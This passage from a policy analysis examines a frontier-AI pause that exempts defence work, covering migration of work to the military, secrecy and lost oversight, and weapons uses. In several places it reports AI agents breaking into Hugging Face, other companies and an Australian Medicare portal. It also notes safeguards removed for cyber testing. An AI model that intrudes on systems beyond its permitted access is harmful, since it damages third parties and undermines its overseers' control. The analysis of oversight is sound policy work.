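The table omits the AI Arsenal plan's $29.5 billion because it probably overlaps with the $46.0 billion for infrastructure. The drone money would buy aircraft, interceptors and logistics, and only part of it, such as the $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together, could employ many AI researchers.

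All the requested Pentagon money in the table is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass outside the normal annual budget. Breaking Defense reported in the spring that Congress had pushed the package "indefinitely down the road" (*Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails*, 2026). Experts told Air & Space Forces Magazine that without the package, the Pentagon would face hard choices between expensive weapons and cheap drones (*Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*).

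The Pentagon's drone request shows how much AI work could disappear into military programmes. The Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill adds $3 billion for the group, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

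Even after Congress approves money, the Pentagon can take a long time to spend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-off package almost a year after Congress passed it. If laboratories had to stop work next month, some could not wait that long for military funding.

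On present budgets, military programmes could not absorb most of the paused work. If Congress granted the whole $48.9 billion for AI, it would equal about 7% of what the four companies are investing, or about 13% of the paused investment if a pause stopped half of it. To absorb 30% of the full amount, the armed forces would need about $219 billion a year, more than the $203 billion that the Senate committee's bill provides for all military research, development and testing.

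But the comparison overstates the protection in one respect, because a government could continue the industry's most advanced work without absorbing the whole industry. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, writes that Google spent more than $100 million to train its Gemini model, and that the cost of training leading models may be growing 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, a comparable run would cost roughly $1.4 billion in late 2026, three years after Gemini's release. This crude extrapolation leaves out failed experiments and most salaries, but $46 billion would pay for about thirty runs of that size. The budget gap therefore limits how much work could migrate much more than it limits how capable an exempt model could be.

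The gap may also shrink once a pause begins. The companies have already paid for their chips, so the government would only cover rent and running costs. The rent would be low if nobody else could use the chips. Legislators might also approve more money for military AI if they thought it was the only frontier work still under way.

### A simple model of when migration cancels the benefit

A small model shows how migration and danger combine. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that civilian laboratories do an amount of work W, and that each unit of it carries one unit of risk. Exempt programmes already do an amount E, and each unit of exempt work carries k times the risk of a civilian unit. Risk is proportional to work, so the total without a pause is

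W + kE.

Now a pause stops all the civilian work, and a share s of it migrates into exempt programmes. The migrated work, sW, now carries k units of risk per unit of work. The total becomes

ksW + kE.

Existing exempt work appears in both totals, so it cancels out. The pause changes total risk by W(ks − 1) and lowers it only when ks < 1, that is, when k < 1/s.

| Share of paused work that migrates (s) | Exempt work must be less risky than this multiple of civilian work (1/s) |
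|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.07 | about 14 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | about 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

At s = 0.3, a pause would backfire if military work were more than about 3.3 times as risky per unit as civilian work, and at s = 0.1 the threshold rises to ten times. If the spending figures are a fair guide to s, exempt work would have to be much more dangerous than civilian work to cancel the pause's benefit. This is the best quantitative argument that a pause with an exemption would still be better than no pause. In this model, though, a pause that also covered defence would always leave less risk than one that exempted it, so the argument doesn't support the exemption itself.

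The result depends heavily on the assumption that risk is proportional to work. Much of the danger may come from the few projects at the frontier. In that case, s should measure the share of frontier work that migrates, not the share of all spending. The frontier share could be large even when total migration is small, because an agency would probably recruit the best team and leave the rest idle.

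The model also keeps k fixed, but a pause could make existing exempt work more dangerous by cutting it off from civilian safety research. Suppose k rises from 3 to 5, and existing exempt work amounts to 5% of civilian work. This adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to the risk, so the condition becomes 5s + 0.1 < 1. The pause then lowers risk only if less than 18% of the work migrates, compared with 20% if k had been 5 all along. The effect is small in this example, but it grows with the size of the military programme.

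The model leaves out time as well. A pause could lower all later risk by giving researchers a year to improve alignment, or raise it by giving military programmes a year's lead. The model also ignores work that moves abroad and rivals that speed up in response. It is useful mainly for making the debate more rigorous. Anyone who thinks an exemption would make a pause worse than useless should be prepared to estimate roughly how much work would move and how much riskier it would become.

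### Frazier's military-AI complex

In a November 2024 article, Frazier, a law scholar, criticised the Biden administration's national-security memorandum on AI, which Memorandum 11 has since replaced. Frazier was concerned with who would hold power after government and industry had become closely tied. The article doesn't discuss a pause.

President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about the "disastrous rise of misplaced power" as the armed forces and the arms industry came to depend on each other. Frazier expects the same pattern with AI. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. Faster procurement lets them exploit the government's lack of other suppliers, and the contracts entrench their lead. The government then becomes dependent on them, as it has on Boeing, one of only three companies competing to launch its national-security satellites. Congress has had to consider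 what to do if Boeing went bankrupt. Frazier also argues that national-security work delays civilian benefits such as safer cars and better cancer treatment.

A pause with a defence exemption would strengthen parts of this argument. The leading companies now earn far more from businesses and consumers than from the armed forces, so they can afford to lose a military contract. If a pause stopped civilian development, the government would become the only lawful customer for new frontier models. The exempt contractors would then have a financial interest in keeping both the exemption and the pause, since the pause would hold back potential competitors. Their lobbying could keep a temporary measure in force for years.

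Events since 2024 count against the claim that a few companies would capture the government. The Pentagon has added suppliers, and it quickly replaced Anthropic for most classified work when the two fell out. It looks more like a powerful buyer than a captive one. Memorandum 11 also calls for buying from several vendors, which is close to the first of Frazier's three principles, a competitive market for government AI. But it does nothing to advance the second, that the United States should reduce tension with China and other adversaries instead of racing them. The third, that the government should rely only on thoroughly vetted models, fits badly with an order to field the newest ones without delay. A pause might also shift power from the buyer to its suppliers, because a ministry that had exempted only two or three contractors would have few alternatives if one of them made demands.

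### The reply about secret projects

The concern that AI work would move into military programmes overlaps with an older objection to any ban, that somebody will carry on in secret. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection in response to the proposals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The post argues that a ban might merely let an underground laboratory win the race instead, and predicts that companies would race harder as a ban came closer.

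One commenter answered that a secret project is more likely to exist now than under a moratorium, because there are hardly any controls yet. The commenter argued that a good moratorium would leave such a project with fewer resources, and so less chance of finishing before the conditions for ending the moratorium are met, but conceded that a badly designed one might raise the project's chance of winning.

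Both statements can be true, because the chance that a secret project wins is the chance that it exists multiplied by its chance of winning if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a moratorium such a project has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 2% chance of beating the large laboratories. Its overall chance of winning is then 1%. A weak moratorium might cut the chance that the project exists to 30% but raise its chance of winning to 20% by stopping all its competitors, which makes the overall chance 6%. A strong moratorium that cut the chance of existing to 10%, and restricted the project's access to chips enough to keep its chance of winning to 5%, would lower the overall chance to 0.5%.

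Much of the disagreement in the thread is about how many resources superintelligence would need. The post's author thinks it may be relatively easy to build, and that small groups look harmless only because the big laboratories are so far ahead. The commenter expects it to take a lot of compute or expensive research, which a moratorium could restrict. The commenter also doubts how far the argument holds for classified research, since parallel academic communities already work on military problems out of public view.

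This doubt matters for a national-security exemption because an exempt programme, unlike an underground project, is certain to exist and can buy chips and hire researchers openly. The moratorium removes its civilian competitors without making the programme itself any less likely. A defence contract also restores the business incentive that PauseAI says a ban would remove, which is its reason for expecting underground work to shrink. The group accepts that a pause weakened by political compromise might be worse than none. Its examples are a purely national pause and a badly enforced international one, but a broad military exemption could have a similar result.

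### Military emissions under the Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, and American negotiators, under pressure from the Pentagon, obtained special treatment for armed forces. Countries could leave out of their national totals only the fuel they sold for international flights and voyages, and emissions from multilateral operations under the United Nations Charter. Emissions from tank exercises and from heating bases at home still counted. Congress was not satisfied, and in 1998 it passed a provision to stop the protocol from restricting the training, operations or equipment of US forces.

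There is no good evidence that the exemption moved emissions into the armed forces. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so its companies had no limit to escape. American military fuel use fell after the Cold War, rose with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and later fell again, which fits the demands of war much better than an effort to avoid climate rules. European countries were bound by the protocol, but no one has shown that their civilian industries moved work into defence ministries to avoid its limits. Reporting on military emissions is incomplete, so some reclassification could have gone unnoticed, though probably not on a large scale.

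The exemption left existing activity untouched, which is a counterexample to the idea that any defence exemption will pull work towards it. The same may not hold for AI, because a frontier laboratory can do nearly the same work for the armed forces as for a bank, and the armed forces want the result. By contrast, a cement works can't do its business as an army unit, and a defence ministry had no use for extra emissions.

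### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological agents except for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exception lets states make vaccines and study defences against disease, but the convention has no inspectorate.

The Soviet Union sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it, then in 1973 created Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only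 after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989.

In this case, work moved in the opposite direction from the one that critics of an AI exemption fear. The Soviet state put new weapons research into institutes that looked civilian, because the treaty permitted peaceful work. This exception gave the research a cover, though the weapons remained unlawful. It probably did not cause the programme, since the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades and its leaders suspected that the Americans were cheating too. With no inspectors, they could have continued under a treaty that had no exception.

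The United States took the opposite course under the same wording. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the government turned part of the army's research centre at Fort Detrick over to cancer research while keeping a defensive programme. The text of the exception therefore cannot explain the different outcomes, which depended on whether each government wanted to stop.

The Soviet case is most relevant to relabelling. It shows that when a rule permits or forbids work according to its purpose, and both kinds of work use much the same laboratories and skills, a state can hide a very large forbidden programme for well over a decade. It is weaker evidence on how much work would migrate under an AI pause, because Soviet scientists went where the state sent them, whereas American laboratories could choose whether to take the contracts. On the other hand, a laboratory that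 trained a frontier model under a lawful exemption would need only a contract, not the elaborate deception that Biopreparat had to maintain.

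## What oversight is lost when AI work is classified

An American agency that sponsored a frontier model under a lawful exemption could classify the work, so that only people with a security clearance and an approved need to know could lawfully see it. It would not need a cover like that of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme that posed as a medicines company. The public would learn almost nothing, but members of Congress, inspectors general and judges might still learn a good deal. How much oversight is lost depends largely on how well these few people can oversee the work without help from outside experts, journalists and users.

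### How classification works

Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to train a model and wants the work kept secret. An official with the authority to classify information first decides which facts would harm national security if they came out. A 2009 executive order sets the levels: Confidential if their release would cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The Pentagon writes these decisions into a guide and adds security terms to the contract. The guide could cover the model's training data, weights and safety tests, as well as the purpose of the project.

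The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. It does not cover what the company learned earlier with its own money. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who apply that rule may be the ones with something to hide.

The company's staff then need clearances, and investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records. A clearance doesn't entitle anyone to read a particular file, because whoever holds the file must also agree that the reader needs it for official work. An alignment researcher with a Top Secret clearance at another agency would have no right to see the model's test results. The most sensitive intelligence also has to stay in secure rooms, where staff can't have phones or personal computers. An engineer who noticed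 something odd in a training log could not send the log to a friend at another laboratory for a second opinion.

A special access programme further restricts the work to a list of approved people. The Pentagon acknowledges that some of these programmes exist and conceals others. If it put a frontier model into a concealed programme, safety researchers elsewhere in the department might not know to ask about it.

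### Who can still see classified work

Members of Congress need no clearance, but their aides do. The committees that oversee and fund defence receive a yearly report on special access programmes and normally get 30 days' notice of a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the full report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. These lawmakers may have few aides able to help, and they can't ask a university for advice on a disputed safety test.

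The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate classified programmes. The defence secretary may halt an investigation on national-security grounds, but Congress must then be told. The president can also remove the inspector general. President Trump did so in January 2025, when he also dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reverse them.

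Judges need no clearance either, but they can act only when someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. Plaintiffs who are allowed to sue may still be unable to get the evidence. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold it as a state secret. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little or nothing about the secret equipment on board.

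An employee with a clearance can lawfully take a classified concern to an inspector general and, by following set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress, but taking it to a newspaper may be a crime.

### What outsiders learn about a civilian model

A company that releases a frontier model usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found. Some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release or read material left out of public reports, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. After release, anyone with an account can look for faults in the model.

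Companies also disclose some of their failures. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Anthropic confirmed its own models had hacked other companies three times, after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state and protects some employees who raise concerns.

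| Channel | Civilian frontier model | Classified military model |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | System card, usually public at release | Sponsor and approved officials |
| Outside evaluators | At the company's invitation | Need a clearance and the sponsor's consent |
| Users | Anyone with an account | Authorised personnel |
| Incidents | Companies publish some; California requires reports of the worst | Internal reports, perhaps a closed briefing |
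| Journalists | Can interview staff | Sources risk prosecution |
| Courts | Can order a company to produce documents | Government may withhold state secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Regulators, with some legal protection | Inspectors general and committees of Congress |
| Legislators | Public hearings | Closed briefings, sometimes for very few members |

The civilian column somewhat overstates the oversight of companies, because much of it depends on their goodwill. It also describes oversight of a released model. While a company is still training a model, or using it only internally, outsiders know little more than the company chooses to tell them. Classification therefore removes the least public oversight during development and the most once the model is in use, when millions of people would have been testing a civilian model.

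### The unpublished testing framework

Secrecy also spread to civilian models in 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's test of hacking ability and the threshold at which a model counts as "covered" are both classified, and officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the voluntary framework itself, which the White House finished by its August deadline but declined to publish. An official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified.

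On 4 August, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the government's 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. These precautions sound sensible, and it is hard to see what an enemy would gain from reading about them. Companies that were not invited did not know the rules that might later apply to them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public did not know which "trusted partners" would get the strongest models early.

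The White House was also working with companies on safety measures that neither side made public, and lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

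The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the group acted because it believed the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

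Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages and releases none of them. One is the seven-page framework itself, and another 28 are messages that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cites commercial confidentiality and the privacy of official deliberations.

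The national-security ground protects only information that officials have properly classified, yet in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Either that remark was imprecise or someone classified at least part of the document afterwards. Classifying it later would not necessarily be improper, since the 2009 order lets an agency classify a document after a member of the public requests it, provided that a senior official takes responsibility. But it would mean that rules for private companies were classified only after people had asked to read them.

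In June, officials also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the government's main civilian one, to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

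Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knew the exact hacking test could train a model to score just under the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, argued roughly this in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, saying there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A Semafor columnist offered a milder explanation, that the government has little to hide because it has not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. That may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the document.

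The administration's AI task force and company leaders also took a step toward more oversight on 3 December, when they set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). An auditor would still need a clearance to examine a company's classified work.

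The framework is weak evidence about exempt military programmes, because it concerns commercial models and voluntary reviews. The public would, if anything, know less about such a programme. Reporters learned the framework's contents because people in industry were free to talk to them, and the lawsuit produced a list of what the government was withholding. For a concealed special access programme, the government could refuse to confirm that any records exist.

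### Leicht's argument that secrecy feeds itself

Anton Leicht's essay *Locked Down*, on the growing role of security agencies in AI policy, argues that classification reinforces itself. Once an agency classifies what it knows about a model's dangers, outsiders can no longer check its judgement. The agency can then claim that only it has the knowledge, secure facilities and staff to make the next decision. If politicians accept this, the agency learns more, classifies that too, and has a stronger claim the next time. The claim may become true, because civilian bodies that lose access also lose the expertise to compete.

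Leicht considers the security risks real and expects governments to take more control whatever their critics do, though he does not think anyone is plotting this. In his account, officials react to each scare with a sweeping restriction, soften it under protest, and keep part of it. The executive order gives the NSA no power to block a model, but the agency will see the strongest ones first and could delay a release by testing slowly. Leicht also points out that two independent safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of examining what went wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. He expects many people who care about safety would have felt much worse if an ill-equipped intelligence agency had done it.

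The government's shift from an unclassified framework to a claim of grave damage fits this argument, but it is a single episode, and officials may simply have wanted to avoid criticism of an unfinished document. Leicht also gives a counterexample: the Commerce Department's testing centre seemed finished but regained a role because its staff were good at the work. He wrote in August, and the reports from November make that recovery look less secure.

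Cryptography is a better test of whether the loop can break. In the early 1970s, the NSA and its British counterpart held most of the world's expertise in codes. Academics without clearances then published public-key cryptography, which now protects online banking, and by the end of the 1990s the American government had largely given up trying to control strong encryption. Leicht treats encryption as an exception because it spreads easily, whereas AI relies on enormous data centres that a government can control. The academics also broke the NSA's monopoly by doing the research themselves, whereas a pause that exempted defence would forbid civilian researchers to build the models they needed to challenge an agency's claims. Leicht's argument is therefore more convincing for a pause of this kind than for present policy.

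### The Pentagon's independent testing office

A reviewer with a clearance, technical skill and no stake in a project's success could make up for much of the lost public scrutiny. The Pentagon has an office meant to do this for weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. It judges whether a weapon is ready for combat before mass production starts, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

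In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, citing redundant work and savings of $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its breakdown by area adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later, and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled, while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. All three sources give 30 civilian posts after the cuts. The partial recovery matters for AI because the team that assesses cyber security went from ten posts to five and then back to nine.

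The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes or work in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months.

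Two of the findings bear directly on an exempt AI programme. The office lost secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. Staff also feared that the armed forces could avoid some testing by sending projects down a faster purchasing route. The demand in Memorandum 11 for the newest models "without delay" would favour that sort of route. In February 2026 the office was watching 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on the faster route, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes, which suggests that the present duty is unclear.

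On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site in mid-August and then archived them (POGO). All the reports were unclassified, and the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version each year.

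The testing office has never overseen the training of frontier models, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the second opinions it provides without affecting safety. But the episode still shows that the head of a department was able to cut most of the civilian posts in an independent office that reviews the department's own weapons, even though Congress had created the office by statute.

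### Scrutiny without the public

Military work does have controls that commercial laboratories lack. Congress votes on its budget every year, and it is hard to fund billions of dollars' worth of chips without some committee knowing. Officers answer to a chain of command and can face a court martial, whereas an employee who ignores a company's voluntary safety policy risks little more than dismissal. Military lawyers review new weapons for compliance with the law of war. Memorandum 11 requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national-security agencies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) counts this requirement among the signs that the administration has become more careful.

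Classified sites should also be better protected against spies stealing a model's weights, because they have vetted staff and networks cut off from the internet. An isolated network would make it harder for the model to break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did. But the protection has limits. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

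It is harder to say whether lawmakers and judges can replace public scrutiny. For years after 2006, the NSA secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls under orders from a secret court and with the knowledge of Congress's intelligence committees. Neither the court nor the committees stopped it. After the contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection. The secret court had heard only the government's side, so no opposing lawyer had made the argument that later won in the appeals court.

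Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search databases for signs of terrorism, shows how differently Congress can act in public and in secret. After an outcry, Congress cut off the project's funding in 2003, but a classified annex to the same law let some of the research continue for foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of it had moved to an office at the NSA. Congress had approved this, but the people whose protests had ended the public project had no say in which research continued.

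In both cases the insiders had lawful access but no opponents who could tell them what they had missed. The lack of opponents would probably matter more for a frontier model than for phone records. Lawmakers can understand what collecting phone records means, but they would need expert help to judge whether a safety test had ruled out dangerous behaviour, and most of the relevant experts would have no clearance.

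### The Medicare breach

Civilian companies can also be slow to disclose. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was not unusual. Coleman (2026) observed in the newsletter *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that OpenAI and others were still releasing details of the summer's incidents weeks afterwards, which left the public with little basis for an informed opinion.

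A well-run military programme might have done better, since an officer who discovered the breach would have had to report it up the chain of command. But that report would have gone to American officials, who would have decided whether to tell Australia. They might have told a close ally quickly, but if the breach had exposed a secret hacking tool, they would also have had a reason to say nothing. Australian patients would have had no company to question or sue.

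## Weapons and other destructive uses

Armed forces want different things from a model than banks and hospitals do. If the armed forces became the main customer for frontier work, their needs would shape its funding, training data, tests and usage limits. The loss of outside scrutiny would therefore matter more than if an exempt programme built the same models as a civilian laboratory.

### How a sponsor changes a model

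Funding determines which problems engineers work on. A laboratory that depends on subscriptions concentrates on office work and programming. If it depended on defence contracts instead, it would do more intelligence analysis, planning and weapons work. The armed forces can also supply data that no commercial customer has, such as drone footage, intercepted messages and records of past strikes. Developers can use this data to tune a model that has already learned general skills from ordinary text.

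Tests matter because developers improve what they measure. A commercial laboratory counts a model's refusal to help someone attack a computer network as a success, but a military cyber unit would call that a fault and ask its contractor to fix it.

Even without a pause, national-security customers already use a version of Claude with weaker safeguards than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial model has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The national-security version, Claude Gov, has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic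 worked with the agency to fix this. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

These changes are reasonable, since analysts who track bomb-makers need to ask the model about bombs. They affect which requests the model will fulfil more than how capable it is. In a long pause, the changes could go deeper, because developers would design new models for military customers from the start instead of adapting commercial ones.

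### Autonomous weapons and targeting

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human action. Many weapons now in use are partly autonomous. In Ukraine, for example, a soldier may choose the target and let software steer the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

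*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, including drones, robot vehicles, ships and command software. Of these, 14 were already deployed, according to public information from 2019 to 2024. Deployment does not prove that AI chose any targets. Russia's Lancet drone, for instance, only "reportedly" has autonomous targeting.

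Armed drones usually carry a small image-recognition model that needs far less compute than a frontier model. A pause on frontier training would therefore not affect most of them, even without a national-security exemption. Frontier models are more useful in command centres, where they help staff search intelligence, draft plans and rank possible targets.

### Offensive cyber operations

Frontier models matter much more in hacking, because the skill that lets a model write and repair software also lets it find and exploit flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

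Models have improved quickly since then. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost with the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real, defended network would be harder to take over.

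The institute was testing commercial models, so an armed force that wanted this cyber ability would need little special model training, only a copy without the usual safeguards. For cyber operations, moving to a military sponsor matters mainly because it changes the limits on how the models can be used.

### Research on new weapons

AI can also help scientists design weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. There is little public information on whether such models have improved a weapon. A designer still needs materials, experiments and years of engineering, so faster calculation may save less time than it seems to.

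The risk is easier to see in chemistry and biology. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to favour toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including a known nerve agent. The researchers made none of them, and producing a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. But the experiment showed how a change in what developers reward can turn a medical tool into a weapons tool.

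In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the safeguards on their strongest models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Treaties and federal law would forbid an exempt American programme from building biological or chemical weapons, but it could lawfully design nuclear weapons and study dangerous pathogens for defence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

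In autumn 2025 the Department of War wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026, while the talks continued, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. In it he told the department to use models without usage constraints that might limit lawful military applications, and to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

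Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run them. The department did not accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

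Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

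On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. It cited Anthropic's refusal and the company's ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode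 raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Any armed force has reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw during an operation. But the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. The ruling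 left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, was more deferential and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the financial risk to one company was "relatively contained", whereas a suspension would have involved judges in how the department obtained AI during a war.

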